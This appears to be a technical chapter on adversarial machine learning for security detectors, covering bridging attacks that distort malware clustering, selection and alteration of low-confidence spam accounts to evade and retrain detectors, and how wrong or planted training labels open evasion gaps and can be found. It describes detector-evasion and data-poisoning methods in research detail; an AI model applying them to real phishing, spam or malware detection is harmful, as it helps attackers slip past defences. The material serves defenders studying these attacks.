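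Rare attacks can go unnoticed in large clusters. The six pages in A that evade easily might all be of one unusual type, such as login forms on hijacked university sites, mixed in with 54 ordinary pages. A random test of ten pages would miss all six nearly a third of the time. The defender can reduce this risk by dividing large clusters again and by testing some of the samples farthest from the centre as well as the random ones. The defender should exclude these extra samples from the estimated rate, since they were chosen for being unusual. If a rare type has too few examples to study, the defender can collect more or generate synthetic ones.

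K-means can also produce different clusters when it starts from different centres. To check for this, the defender can repeat the clustering with new starting centres, or with a tenth of the samples left out, and count the pairs of samples that share a cluster in one run but not in the other. Suppose one run groups four pages as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Three of the six pairs have changed, because page 3 has joined pages 1 and 2 and separated from page 4. A difference in evasion rate between clusters this unstable would mean little.

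Biggio and colleagues use a related measure in both studies. They write a clustering as a table Y with a row for each sample and a column for each cluster, containing 1 where the sample belongs to the cluster and 0 elsewhere. The distance between two clusterings is then

d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where an entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two samples share a cluster. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each changed pair appears twice in the table, so the three changed pairs in the example give √6, or about 2.45.

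Clusters that survive such reruns may still be easy to attack. Biggio and colleagues warn that research on cluster stability does not directly address security, because an attacker's samples are not random noise. The attacker can place them exactly where they do the most damage.

### Attacks on the clustering itself

Many organisations collect samples from sources that anyone, including attackers, can submit to. The 2013 and 2014 studies tested what happens when an attacker adds samples to data that a defender groups with single linkage. The attacker in both studies knew the data, the features and the clustering method, so the results describe a worst case.

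The main attack exploits the fact that single linkage measures the gap between two clusters by their closest pair of samples. Adding a sample about halfway between the clusters roughly halves the gap and may cause them to merge. The researchers called such samples bridges and tested several ways of choosing them against adding samples at random.

In the 2013 malware experiment, each run used 475 programs drawn at random from 1,000 that other researchers had collected in March 2010. The attacker could add up to 25 samples, or 5% of the resulting data. After each addition, the algorithm chose the number of clusters again so that the clustering stayed as close as possible to the original. A real defender couldn't do this without already knowing the correct clusters, so a bridging attack might do more damage in practice. Even with this advantage for the defender, the most effective attacks raised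 the number of clusters from about 9 to between 20 and 25. Cutting at a shorter distance can keep bridged clusters apart, but it also breaks up other clusters. Samples added at random only formed new clusters.

Biggio and colleagues found a much stronger effect on images of handwritten digits. They used 330 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6, with 784 pixels per image as features, and began with one cluster per digit. When the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, about two images, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 100, the maximum the researchers allowed. Each cluster still contained almost only one digit. But 100 clusters among 990 samples would average about ten samples each, too few for a defender to compare evasion rates reliably.

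The 2013 study also tested whether an attacker could hide samples inside an existing cluster. The researchers took 100 images of the digit 3 and moved each one towards the most similar 6. With changes of up to about 3 to 4 units of Euclidean distance, the 3s and 6s formed a single cluster, although the example shown in the paper still looked like a 3. Larger changes worked less well because the altered images moved too close to the 6s to bridge the gap to the remaining 3s, and the algorithm separated some of the 3s from the 6s again. An attacker might use the same method to hide weak phishing pages in a cluster of pages that are mostly hard to disguise, where a small random test could miss them.

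In 2014, Biggio and colleagues moved to a more realistic target, Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by how it behaves when run in an isolated test environment. They set it to record whether each of about 80 kinds of event occurred and to use single linkage. They tested it on Malheur's own public collection of 3,131 samples, gathered up to August 2009, and on 657 samples from five malware families prominent in 2013. For each collection, they chose the cutoff on one half, attacked the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. They built each bridge by only adding events to a real malware sample, so the program would still work.

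On the older collection, the most effective attacks reduced 40 clusters to 5 when the added samples made up 2%, and to a single cluster at 5%. Adding random samples again did not change how the other samples were grouped. The clusters probably merged here, instead of breaking up as in 2013, because the cutoff came from the other half of the data and did not adapt to the attack. In the example with clusters A, B and C, merging all three would leave one cluster of 100 pages with an evasion rate of 36%, and the defender would no longer see that B and C needed attention first.

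The attack did less damage to the 2013 malware. After a certain point the proposed bridges lay too far from the clusters they were meant to join, and the clusters never merged completely. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attacker had fewer ways to alter a sample because this collection had fewer features. That may be part of the reason, but the difference was small, with 78 features in this collection and 85 in the other.

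The remaining damage was considerable. The distance from the original clustering reached 250 for one attack on 329 samples, which the paper describes as 250 changed pairs. But the paper's formula takes a square root, so if the reported value follows that formula, 250 corresponds to about 31,000 changed pairs out of 54,000.

Neither study tested a defence or applied the attack to phishing pages. The 2013 paper suggests that methods based on averages, such as k-means, may resist bridges better because one added sample barely moves the centre of a large cluster. However, these methods may not stop an attacker from hiding samples. A defender can still cluster the data with and without submissions from unverified sources, then count the pairs of remaining samples that are grouped together in only one of the two results. If there are many, the defender should inspect the submissions that caused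 the change before relying on the clusters.

Adding samples to the clustering doesn't change the evasion cost of any existing page, as long as the detector stays the same. The defender should therefore store each tested page's evasion cost and the disguise that worked. If a cluster later proves unreliable, the defender can regroup the tested pages without repeating the searches.

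## Selecting low-confidence samples: a study of spam accounts

Clustering still requires a search on some samples from every group. A quicker way to choose samples is to take the ones the detector is least sure about. In *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation*, Liu, Yang and Hu (2018) tried this on spam accounts from Twitter and Yelp. They selected those that a detector caught with the least confidence, altered copies of them as a spammer might, and retrained the detector on the copies.

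Liu and colleagues call the selected accounts evasion-prone. Confidence can be a poor measure of how much effort a disguise takes, as shown on pages P and Q, but in this study the researchers use it only to choose which accounts serve as seeds. They account for effort later, when they alter copies of the seeds.

### The uncertainty score

For a detector that outputs a probability, the uncertainty score of an account x is

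u = 1 − P(spam | x).

An account that the detector considers 55% likely to be spam gets 0.45, and one it considers 98% likely gets 0.02. Neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of trees can all supply such a probability. For a detector that only computes a weighted sum, with positive values meaning spam, the score is

u = −(w·x + b).

An account with a sum of 0.2 gets −0.2 and an account with a sum of 4 gets −4, so the first again ranks higher. The two formulas use different scales, so a defender can only compare scores from the same detector.

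Despite its name, the score keeps rising after an account crosses the decision boundary. A spam account to which the detector assigns a 10% probability of being spam scores 0.9, even though the detector is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues take their seeds from spammers that the detector caught, so a defender who copies the method should remove the missed ones before ranking.

Low-confidence accounts are attractive seeds because a small change may be enough to disguise them. One operator often controls many accounts, so the effort per account matters. Working only with these accounts also saves computing time, and Liu and colleagues expect to learn more from them about how the detector should change. But some low-confidence accounts may simply have the wrong label, so the label check still comes first.

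More recent work on images has looked for measures that don't need a detector. *OTI* (2026) uses the strength of the texture on a picture's main object to rate how easily an attacker can alter the picture. Spam accounts have no obvious counterpart to texture, and a measure that ignores the detector can't reveal weaknesses specific to one detector.

### A simple model around each seed

To decide which features to change, Liu and colleagues build a small, readable model of how the detector behaves near each seed. They generate random points around the seed, run the detector on each point, and fit the simple model h to the detector's answers by minimizing

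Σ exp(−‖x − x′‖² / η²) · (f(x′) − h(x′))² + β·c(h).

Here x is the seed, x′ runs over the random points, and f is the detector. The squared term measures the difference between the simple model's output and the detector's. The exponential can give nearby points more weight, but the researchers set η to infinity, so all points count equally. The last term penalizes complicated models.

In most of the tests, h is a LASSO model, a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Suppose the model for one account gives a weight of 3 to how fast the account follows other users, 4 to the share of its posts with links, and 0 to everything else. Those two features then explain the classification, and lowering either one makes the account look less like spam.

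This works for any type of detector, including tree-based ones, whose scores have no usable slope. It works best near the boundary, where the detector labels some of the random points around a seed as spam and others as normal, so the simple model can learn what separates them. Around a high-confidence seed, the detector might label every point as spam. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), a survey, describes explanations of this kind as a way to diagnose a spam detector's weaknesses. It also points out that explanations of neural networks are fragile and that a sensible-looking explanation doesn't guarantee a robust detector.

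The altered copy has the lowest value of h that a fixed budget allows. Liu and colleagues assume that spammers want their accounts to survive for a long time and will use the whole budget to look as normal as possible, rather than make the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Their results therefore show how many copies a detector catches at a given budget, but not the smallest change each account would need to evade it.

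They use two kinds of budget. One limits the Euclidean distance between the seed and the copy and treats all features alike. The other gives each feature b a cost e_b per unit of change and limits the total:

Σ e_b · |x*_b − x_b| ≤ ζ,

where x* is the copy and ζ the budget. If h is a weighted sum, the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest ratio |w_b| / e_b. In the example, suppose following speed costs 2 per unit and links cost 8. One unit of budget lowers h by 3/2 = 1.5 if it goes to following speed, but by only 4/8 = 0.5 if it goes to links. The method therefore spends everything on following speed, although links have the larger weight.

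Liu and colleagues also tried a curved local model called vector flow. It scores a location by whether nearby random points were classified as spam or normal, giving closer points more weight. The best direction can shift as the copy moves, so the changes tend to involve more features.

### Estimating costs from accounts that look less like spam

A defender could estimate the cost of each feature by judgment, as Allagan and colleagues did for phishing pages. Liu and colleagues instead infer it from the data. For each feature they compute three averages: one for normal accounts (x⁻), one for evasion-prone spam accounts (xᵉᵖ) and one for all other spam accounts (x⁺). If xᵉᵖ lies on the same side of x⁺ as x⁻ does, the cost is

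e = 1 / |xᵉᵖ − x⁺|,

and otherwise it is infinite, so the method never changes that feature.

As an invented example, following speed on a scale from 0 to 1 might average 0.50 for other spammers, 0.20 for evasion-prone spammers and 0.10 for normal users. The evasion-prone accounts are 0.30 closer to normal users than the other spammers are, so the cost is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 per unit. That difference is 75% of the 0.40 gap between other spammers and normal users. In the real Twitter data, the percentage for changes in following speed was about 85%, and the researchers concluded that a detector may not be able to rely on this feature. In the share of posts that are replies, the evasion-prone accounts differed from normal users even more than other spammers did. The researchers took this as a sign that spammers prefer not to change that share.

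This formula always assigns an effort of exactly 1 to a change as large as the one observed, because 0.30 × 1/0.30 = 1 whatever the feature. If evasion-prone accounts are on average a year older than other spam accounts and have usernames three letters shorter, the formula treats adding a year of age and removing three letters as equal effort. It does not measure the work needed to make either change, because it uses only the difference between the averages.

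Liu and colleagues also assume that evasion-prone accounts have already taken steps to avoid detection. They don't test this, and their selection method alone could produce the same pattern. For example, four spam accounts might have following speeds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and operators who have never thought about detection. If a detector used only following speed, the two accounts with the lowest confidence would be those at 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3, while the other two average 0.7. Under the formula, this difference of 0.4 would count as a shift towards normal users and give a cost of 2.5, even though the operators hadn't changed anything.

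The effect is strongest for the features the detector relies on most, because they have the most influence on which accounts get low-confidence verdicts. A heavily weighted feature therefore tends to have both a large |w| and a small e, which both raise the ratio |w| / e that determines what the attack changes. Suspensions could add to the problem, because if a platform removes the fastest followers first, the remaining accounts will be slower even if none of them slowed down.

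Some spammers surely do adapt. In *Badly Evolved?*, Alfifi and Caverlee studied Arabic Twitter accounts that had survived for a long time before being suspended. These accounts tried to appear normal, yet they behaved differently from both normal users and other suspended accounts. A defender with dated records could check for deliberate change by comparing the same account before and after the detector came into use. Without such records, it would be safer to treat the estimated costs as a guess and correct the obviously wrong ones, especially the infinite ones. A feature with infinite cost drops out of every test, even though a spammer who needed more replies could easily post some.

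### How well the altered copies evaded detection

The Twitter data came from *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011), which used 60 honeypots, or bait accounts, to attract 36,000 suspected spammers and other abusive accounts. After preparation, Liu and colleagues had 41,499 Twitter users with 28 features each. Their Yelp data covered 16,941 restaurant reviewers with 16 features each, and they counted a reviewer as a spammer if more than 10% of that reviewer's reviews were labeled spam.

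The Yelp labels need some caution because they may come from Yelp's own review filter, whose method is a trade secret. Liu and colleagues cite a report by Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues as their source, and in a companion paper, *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, the same researchers used reviews that the filter had hidden. They judged the filter reasonable because its decisions seemed to match abnormal behaviour, but Kamerer, in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, found that it was much more likely to hide reviews from occasional, isolated reviewers than from prolific ones. If the labels do come from the filter, an honest customer whose only review was hidden would be labelled a spammer.

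On each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and an ensemble. They ranked the spammers by uncertainty score and used a growing share as seeds, starting with the most uncertain and going up to 20%. They made copies by altering every seed by the same distance. As the share grew to include spammers classified with more confidence, the detectors caught more of the copies. When the seeds were chosen at random, usually fewer than half of the copies evaded detection. The paper reports this last result in a single sentence, without figures for each detector.

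This outcome is unsurprising for logistic regression, because ranking the accounts by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. The result is more informative about the other detectors.

*Extracting and Harnessing Interpretation in Data Mining* (Liu, 2021), a dissertation that reprints much of the study, adds success rates for each detector. The seeds were the 4% to 9% (depending on the detector) of spammers with the highest uncertainty scores. The table compares the local-model attack with the better of two attacks that follow the slope of the detector's score.

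| Detector | Twitter: local model | Twitter: best slope attack | Yelp: local model | Yelp: best slope attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 95.8% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| Random forest | 92.5% | 70.2% | 97.2% | 76.9% |
| Neural network | 87.8% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble | 86.3% | 71.6% | 90.9% | 79.8% |

The local model did much better than the slope attacks against the random forest and the ensemble, and slightly worse against the other detectors. The slope attacks couldn't work directly on those two detectors, so Liu ran them on a neural network trained to imitate each one. Part of the gap therefore reflects the imperfect imitation. For a defender whose detector is a random forest, these results are a good reason to test the detector itself instead of a substitute.

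It also helps make up for the missing figures for random seeds. On Yelp, four of the five detectors missed at least 90% of the copies made from selected seeds, at a smaller distance than the 2018 paper used to compare seed sets. The earlier test used a much smaller distance for the fifth detector, the support vector machine, so its results can't be compared in this way. Selection seems to make the attack considerably stronger.

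### Precision and recall after retraining

Liu and colleagues then retrained each detector on the original data and the altered copies, giving equal weight to the error on the original data and the summed error on the copies. They tested the retrained detectors on the unaltered test accounts to see whether retraining harmed ordinary performance. Recall is the share of spammers the detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are spammers. These are the results for copies made under the cost-weighted budget, before and after retraining.

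| Detector | Twitter precision | Twitter recall | Yelp precision | Yelp recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.0% → 86.9% | 88.9% → 91.5% | 79.4% → 77.6% | 85.4% → 91.2% |
| Support vector machine | 93.6% → 90.7% | 92.8% → 94.4% | 90.5% → 88.7% | 88.2% → 89.8% |
| Random forest | 95.2% → 95.2% | 96.2% → 96.5% | 98.8% → 98.5% | 95.1% → 96.4% |
| Neural network | 89.4% → 89.0% | 95.8% → 96.8% | 93.7% → 90.5% | 88.4% → 95.0% |
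| Ensemble | 94.4% → 92.5% | 94.3% → 96.1% | 97.0% → 95.9% | 94.0% → 96.5% |

Recall rose in every case, while precision fell or stayed the same. The copies extend the region that the detector treats as spam, and some normal accounts fall inside the added area. Liu and colleagues note that the combined F1 score hardly changed, but a stable F1 score can hide an increase in false alarms that users would notice. For every 1,000 spammers in the test data, logistic regression on Twitter caught 26 more after retraining and wrongly flagged about 50 more normal accounts. The neural network on Yelp did better, catching 66 more spammers and wrongly flagging about 40 more normal accounts. The random forest on Twitter caught three more spammers with no measurable increase in false alarms.

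Copies made under the Euclidean budget raised recall less in eight of the ten cases. They also lowered precision the most, from 93.7% to 85.8% for the neural network on Yelp. Liu and colleagues suggest that taking costs into account makes the copies more like the crafty spammers the old detectors had missed. The estimated costs may therefore be useful for retraining even if they don't measure effort, because they make the copies resemble existing low-confidence spam.

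### Each retrained detector against each attack

A detector retrained on one kind of altered copy should catch more of that kind, so the researchers also tested each retrained detector against the other attacks. Under the Euclidean budget, they compared the local-model attack with three others: two that follow the slope of the score and one that tries different combinations of features until one passes. Against each of these three, retraining on the local-model copies gave the best detection rate or was second only to retraining on the attack being tested. The local-model attack was also the hardest to stop on Twitter, where detectors retrained on the other attacks caught 46% to 66% of its copies, compared with 75% for detectors retrained on it.

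In that comparison, the most effective attack also supplied the best training data. The two matched less closely when changes had different costs. This test used cost-blind copies, LASSO copies and vector-flow copies. The researchers made the cost-blind copies under the Euclidean budget and then scaled them to the cost limit. Each cell gives the share of attacks that the retrained detectors caught, averaged over the five types, for Twitter and then Yelp.

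| Retrained on | Cost-blind attack | LASSO attack | Vector-flow attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-blind copies | 96% / 95% | 43% / 69% | 59% / 73% |
| LASSO copies | 91% / 93% | 79% / 85% | 81% / 86% |
| Vector-flow copies | 95% / 96% | 74% / 86% | 81% / 87% |

LASSO was the strongest attack, since every retrained detector caught at least as many vector-flow copies as LASSO copies. But on Yelp, retraining on vector-flow copies worked slightly better than retraining on LASSO copies against all three attacks, including LASSO. Liu and colleagues think this is because the LASSO attack kept changing the same few features. On Twitter, nearly all its copies changed only following speed, which they estimated was easy for spammers to change and which strongly influenced the verdict. A detector trained on such copies learns to rely less on following speed but learns little about other disguises.

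They measured this concentration with entropy,

H = −Σ p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the probability that an attack changes feature b. Entropy is zero if every copy changes the same feature and grows as the changes spread out. It was 0.11 for LASSO and 1.28 for vector flow on Twitter, and 1.30 and 1.87 on Yelp. If the logarithm is the natural one, the Twitter figures correspond to an even spread over about 1.1 and 3.6 features.

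The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in diversity between the two attacks was largest on Twitter, yet vector-flow training had no overall advantage there. It did 4 percentage points better against the cost-blind attack, 5 points worse against LASSO, and the same against vector flow. On Yelp its lead was only 1 to 3 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The two local models also differ in shape, so diversity may not be the cause. A defender could isolate the effect of diversity by keeping the LASSO model and limiting how many copies may change the same feature.

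Ignoring costs made a much bigger difference. Detectors trained on cost-blind copies caught 43% of the LASSO attacks on Twitter, while those trained on LASSO copies caught 91% of the cost-blind ones. But the cost-blind copies may have been unusually weak. Any change to a feature of infinite cost exceeds every budget, so scaling such a copy to fit the budget would cancel the change, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

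It is also unclear whether they recalculated the attacks after retraining. They describe the attacks as attempts to evade the retrained detectors, but elsewhere they say the test checks whether the retrained detectors catch the existing copies. If they aimed the attacks at the old detectors, the percentages overstate how well the retrained ones would resist a spammer who adapts.

### The missing comparison with random seeds

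All these retraining results come from copies of evasion-prone accounts. Liu and colleagues compared random and selected seeds only as a basis for attacks, and never retrained a detector on copies of equally many random seeds. The dissertation doesn't add this test. The study shows that low-confidence accounts are easier to disguise and that retraining on their copies can help, but not whether selecting them improved the retraining. The paper also claims as a contribution that it reduces the number of copies retraining needs, but it reports no experiment that varies this number and measures the resulting defence.

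Selection could well help, because a detector has little to learn from a copy of a high-confidence account if the copy still looks like obvious spam. But evasion-prone accounts may all lie near one part of the decision boundary, and training on their copies may improve the detector only there. Random seeds would cover more kinds of spam, including kinds that become easy to disguise when the spammer has a larger budget. They might also reduce precision less, because fewer of their copies would end up among normal accounts.

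A fair test would train one detector on copies of selected seeds and another on copies of random seeds, with the same number of seeds, the same attack and the same budget. The defender would set both detectors to flag the same share of normal accounts, then run a new attack on each, using spam accounts left out of training. These accounts should be a random sample of all caught spammers, since testing only on low-confidence accounts would favour the detector trained on them. A third detector, with half its seeds selected and half random, would show whether a mixture protects better than either alone.

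## Finding and correcting mislabelled training examples

The label check comes before the defender copies any seeds, however they were selected. Wrong labels also make evasion easier on their own, because attackers can get past the classifier by making their pages resemble a phishing page mislabelled as legitimate in the training data.

### How one wrong label opens a gap

Suppose a detector uses a single feature and gives each new page the label of the most similar training page. The training data contain phishing pages at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and legitimate pages at 9, 10, 11 and 12. The boundary is at 7, halfway between 5 and 9, so an attacker has to move a phishing page at 2 by 5 units to evade detection. If someone mislabels the training page at 3 as legitimate, the detector also classifies everything between 2.5 and 3.5 as legitimate, and the attacker has to move the page at 2 by only half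 a unit.

A detector that compares the feature with one threshold can't form such a gap. It would keep its threshold near 7, and its output for page 3 would differ from the recorded label. The damage therefore depends on how closely a detector fits its training data. Large neural networks can fit every label, while a weighted sum of a few features usually can't. Even a very flexible detector can't fit contradictory labels on pages with identical features, so nine correct labels will normally outweigh one wrong label. This gives some protection to phishing detectors whose features have only two or three values, because many pages then have identical features.

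The opposite error, labelling a legitimate page as phishing, causes false alarms on similar legitimate pages. These don't help an attacker directly, but they may help indirectly if the defender responds by making the detector more lenient.

Larger training sets contain more gaps. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong at random, and a region holding 0.1% of the data is small enough that a page can move anywhere within it with few changes. Each training example has a 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 chance of being in the region and mislabelled. With n examples, the chance of at least one mislabelled example in the region is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

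| Training examples | Expected wrong labels in the region | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A defender who collects ten times as much data of the same quality may get a more accurate detector that is also easier to evade.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version of this for many regions at once. In its simplest form, their theorem assumes k small regions of radius ρ, each containing items of only one class. Together the regions hold at least a share c of all items, and each holds at least c/k. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training examples is at least

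(k / (η·c)) · ln(k / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any detector that fits all the labels gives a wrong verdict somewhere within a distance of 2ρ from at least a share c of all items.

For example, 500 regions that each hold 0.1% of the data cover half of it. If 1% of labels are wrong, about 921,000 examples are enough for 95% certainty that half of all items lie within 2ρ of a point the classifier gets wrong. A defender can apply this to evasion by counting only regions of attack samples and setting η to the share of those samples labelled harmless.

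The theorem shows that a disguise exists within that distance, but not that an attacker can find it. Still, the gap contains a real training example, so at least one combination of features in it belongs to a real page. Many disguises found by searching feature space may not match any real page.

### What happened when researchers added wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples from them by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a neural network and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

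With little pixel noise, the images of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it resisted the attack. With more pixel noise, it could tell the images apart well enough to fit every label, and the attack succeeded much more often. At one noise level, the attack's success rate jumped over a range of label error rates where the network still classified almost all unaltered test images correctly, so a defender who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

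In the network's internal representation, most of the successful alterations lay close to mislabelled training examples, as the theory predicts. The effect of training length also fits the theory. The attack found far fewer successful alterations after 20 rounds of training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160 rounds, when it had fitted both. Stopping training early may therefore limit the damage from undetected wrong labels.

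Experiments on the full MNIST collection gave a similar result, with attack success rising much faster than ordinary error as the researchers added wrong labels. But removing all the wrong labels is not enough to make a detector robust because, as Sanyal and colleagues note, classifiers are much easier to fool in practice than memorized errors alone would make them.

### Random, human and planted errors

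It is unclear whether real data contain the dense regions of a single class that the 2020 theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a result that holds for any distribution of data. The defender chooses a set of possible items that contains a share μ of the data and counts the smallest number N of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

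(8N / (μ·η)) · ln(2N / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any detector that fits all the labels can be fooled on at least μ/4 of all items by changes of size ρ. For the 500 regions in the example above, this takes about 7.9 million examples and guarantees a share of only 12.5%. The weaker guarantee is the price of dropping the assumptions.

The number of balls can also grow exponentially with the number of features. The paper roughly estimates that the guarantee would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to apply to MNIST, although the effect is already visible with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem can do much better. They construct data on which a detector can fit many wrong labels by surrounding each with a gap so small that altered items almost never reach it. Ordinary neural networks evidently form larger gaps. The paper suggests that this comes from their tendency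 to learn smooth, simple boundaries, but leaves the result for neural networks as an unproven conjecture.

The effect of label errors on robustness depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which each label was the majority choice of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained networks until they fitted every label, and compared them with networks trained on the same number of uniformly random errors. On both collections, the random errors made networks easier to fool than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

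The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby. For example, suppose half of all pages belong to 10 common types and the other half to 1,000 rare types, and 5% of 1,000 training labels are wrong. Each common type then has about 50 training examples. If the errors are random, each common type has a 92% chance of containing at least one, so nearly half of all pages belong to a type with a mislabelled example. If all 50 errors fall on rare types, they affect at most 50 of those types, which together account for 2.5% of pages.

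This comparison is reassuring only if attackers send the usual mixture of pages and don't concentrate on a rare type with a gap. Errors in security labels may also follow different patterns from the errors people make when sorting pictures. For instance, if a blocklist misses a whole campaign, hundreds of similar pages may enter the data labelled as legitimate.

An attacker who plants wrong labels can put them where they do the most damage. Paleka and Sanyal found that random errors still put at least half as many items at risk as the most damaging planted errors, if the training set is somewhat larger and the changes made to items can be up to twice as large. So a defender shouldn't assume that errors are harmless because nobody planted them. Planted labels can also teach a detector to give a chosen verdict whenever an item contains a certain pattern. Such label-only backdoors are the subject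 of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing training labels.

### Wrong labels in security data

In the spam experiments discussed below, the researchers flipped labels themselves or added attack mail, so none of the experiments measures how often real security labels are wrong. That error rate probably varies a great deal with the source of the labels, so a defender can't safely use a figure from image collections.

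Two foreseeable labelling errors cause false alarms in phishing detectors. A blocklist may still list a hijacked website after its owner has cleaned it up, so the harmless page enters the training data labelled as phishing. A hosting company may also remove a phishing page before the defender's software visits it. The software then records a blank page or a removal notice, still labelled as phishing, and the detector may learn to block removal notices.

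The labelling errors that attackers can exploit come mainly from the examples labelled legitimate. Defenders often collect these from popular websites, which can host phishing pages, or from pages that are on no blocklist, which may include phishing pages too new to be listed. For malware, a defender may label a file by how many antivirus scanners flag it. A file flagged by 4 out of 60 scanners is labelled malicious if the threshold is 3 and harmless if it is 5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but risks labelling new malware as harmless.

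The defender can avoid some of these errors by storing the page as captured, the date of capture and the source of the label. Looking up pages labelled legitimate a second time, a few weeks later, can reveal malicious ones that blocklists and scanners missed at first. The defender should keep the earlier label on record, because the later one may be wrong too.

To estimate the remaining error rate, an analyst can inspect a random sample from each class. If 1% of the pages labelled legitimate are really phishing, a sample of 300 will contain at least one phishing page about 95% of the time. Finding none in 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%, provided the analyst recognizes phishing reliably. A search for individual errors is still needed after such a result, since a 1% error rate is enough to cause many gaps in a large dataset.

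### Comparing each label with its neighbours

The simplest search relies on similar items having the same label. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example, usually by Euclidean distance. If the share of those neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold, the example gets that label. In the number-line example with k = 3, all the nearest neighbours of page 3 are phishing, so the rule corrects its label to phishing.

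The researchers tested relabelling against an attacker who knows the training data and the learning method. The attacker tries flipping each label, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats. On Spambase, the email collection used in the γ experiment, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classification error by 4.5. Relabelling brought the error back to about the same level as without an attack. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

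The test was small, with 100 training emails in each of ten random splits. It also gave the defender an equal number of emails with trustworthy labels for choosing k. The 50% threshold had no effect, because with only two classes one label always has at least half the votes. In a larger dataset, a higher threshold would change fewer correct labels, but Paudice and colleagues found in a test on medical data that it also left more of the attacker's flipped labels uncorrected.

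The rule works best on isolated errors deep inside the other class. These errors also do the most to make evasion easier for pages the detector would otherwise catch easily. The rule can fail badly when errors occur together. Suppose the pages at 2, 3 and 4 are all labelled legitimate. With k = 3, each has at least two neighbours with the same wrong label, so all three keep it. Pages 1 and 5 both have those three pages as their nearest neighbours, so the rule relabels them as legitimate too, and no phishing label remains.

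An attacker could cause this by submitting several similar pages with the same false label. Paudice and colleagues leave for future work attacks in which the planted examples support each other. Merging near-copies first helps, as it does with clustering, because they then count as one neighbour. A defender can also use the rule to list examples for inspection instead of changing their labels automatically.

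Comparing every pair of the 11,055 sites in the UCI data takes about 61 million distance calculations, which is little work for a computer. A million examples would take about 500 billion, so the defender would need a method that finds approximate neighbours without comparing every pair.

### Confident learning

A detector can help find errors in its own training data if it judges each example without having trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, divide the data into four parts, train on three and use the resulting model to classify the fourth, until every example has a probability for each class. They then compute a threshold for each class j,

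tⱼ = average of p(j) over all examples labelled j,

where p(j) is the model's probability that an example belongs to class j. An example is a suspected error if its probability for a class other than its recorded one reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability counts.

Suppose pages labelled phishing have an average phishing probability of 0.80, and pages labelled legitimate have an average legitimate probability of 0.65. These averages are the thresholds for suspecting a label. A page labelled legitimate is suspect if its phishing probability is 0.85, but not if it is 0.55, even though the detector would classify it as phishing. A page labelled phishing is suspect if its legitimate probability is 0.70, since that exceeds the 0.65 threshold. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is consistently more confident about one class,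 which can easily happen when one class is much larger.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by changing labels at random, with some kinds of mistake more common than others. They then removed the examples it flagged as likely mislabelled and retrained the network. These are the results when errors could occur between any two classes.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy without cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning | Share of errors found | Share of suspects that were errors |
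|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 91.1% | 86% | 67% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 86.7% | 91% | 78% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 32.4% | not reported | not reported |

The whole process took less than three hours, including about an hour each for cross-validation and final training. Finding the suspect examples took less than a minute once the probabilities were available, so most of the time is spent training the model several times.

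A security dataset with few errors would be harder to clean efficiently. In the test with 20% wrong labels, the method flagged about 10.6% of the correctly labelled images. At the same rates, on 10,000 pages with 100 wrong labels, it would flag 86 of the errors and about 1,050 correct labels, so only one flagged label in 13 would be wrong. The actual result would probably be better, since a model trained on cleaner data makes fewer mistakes, but this is still a reason to have someone check the flagged labels. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 randomly chosen flagged images from ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that about 58% had a label problem, including images that fit several classes and classes that overlap.

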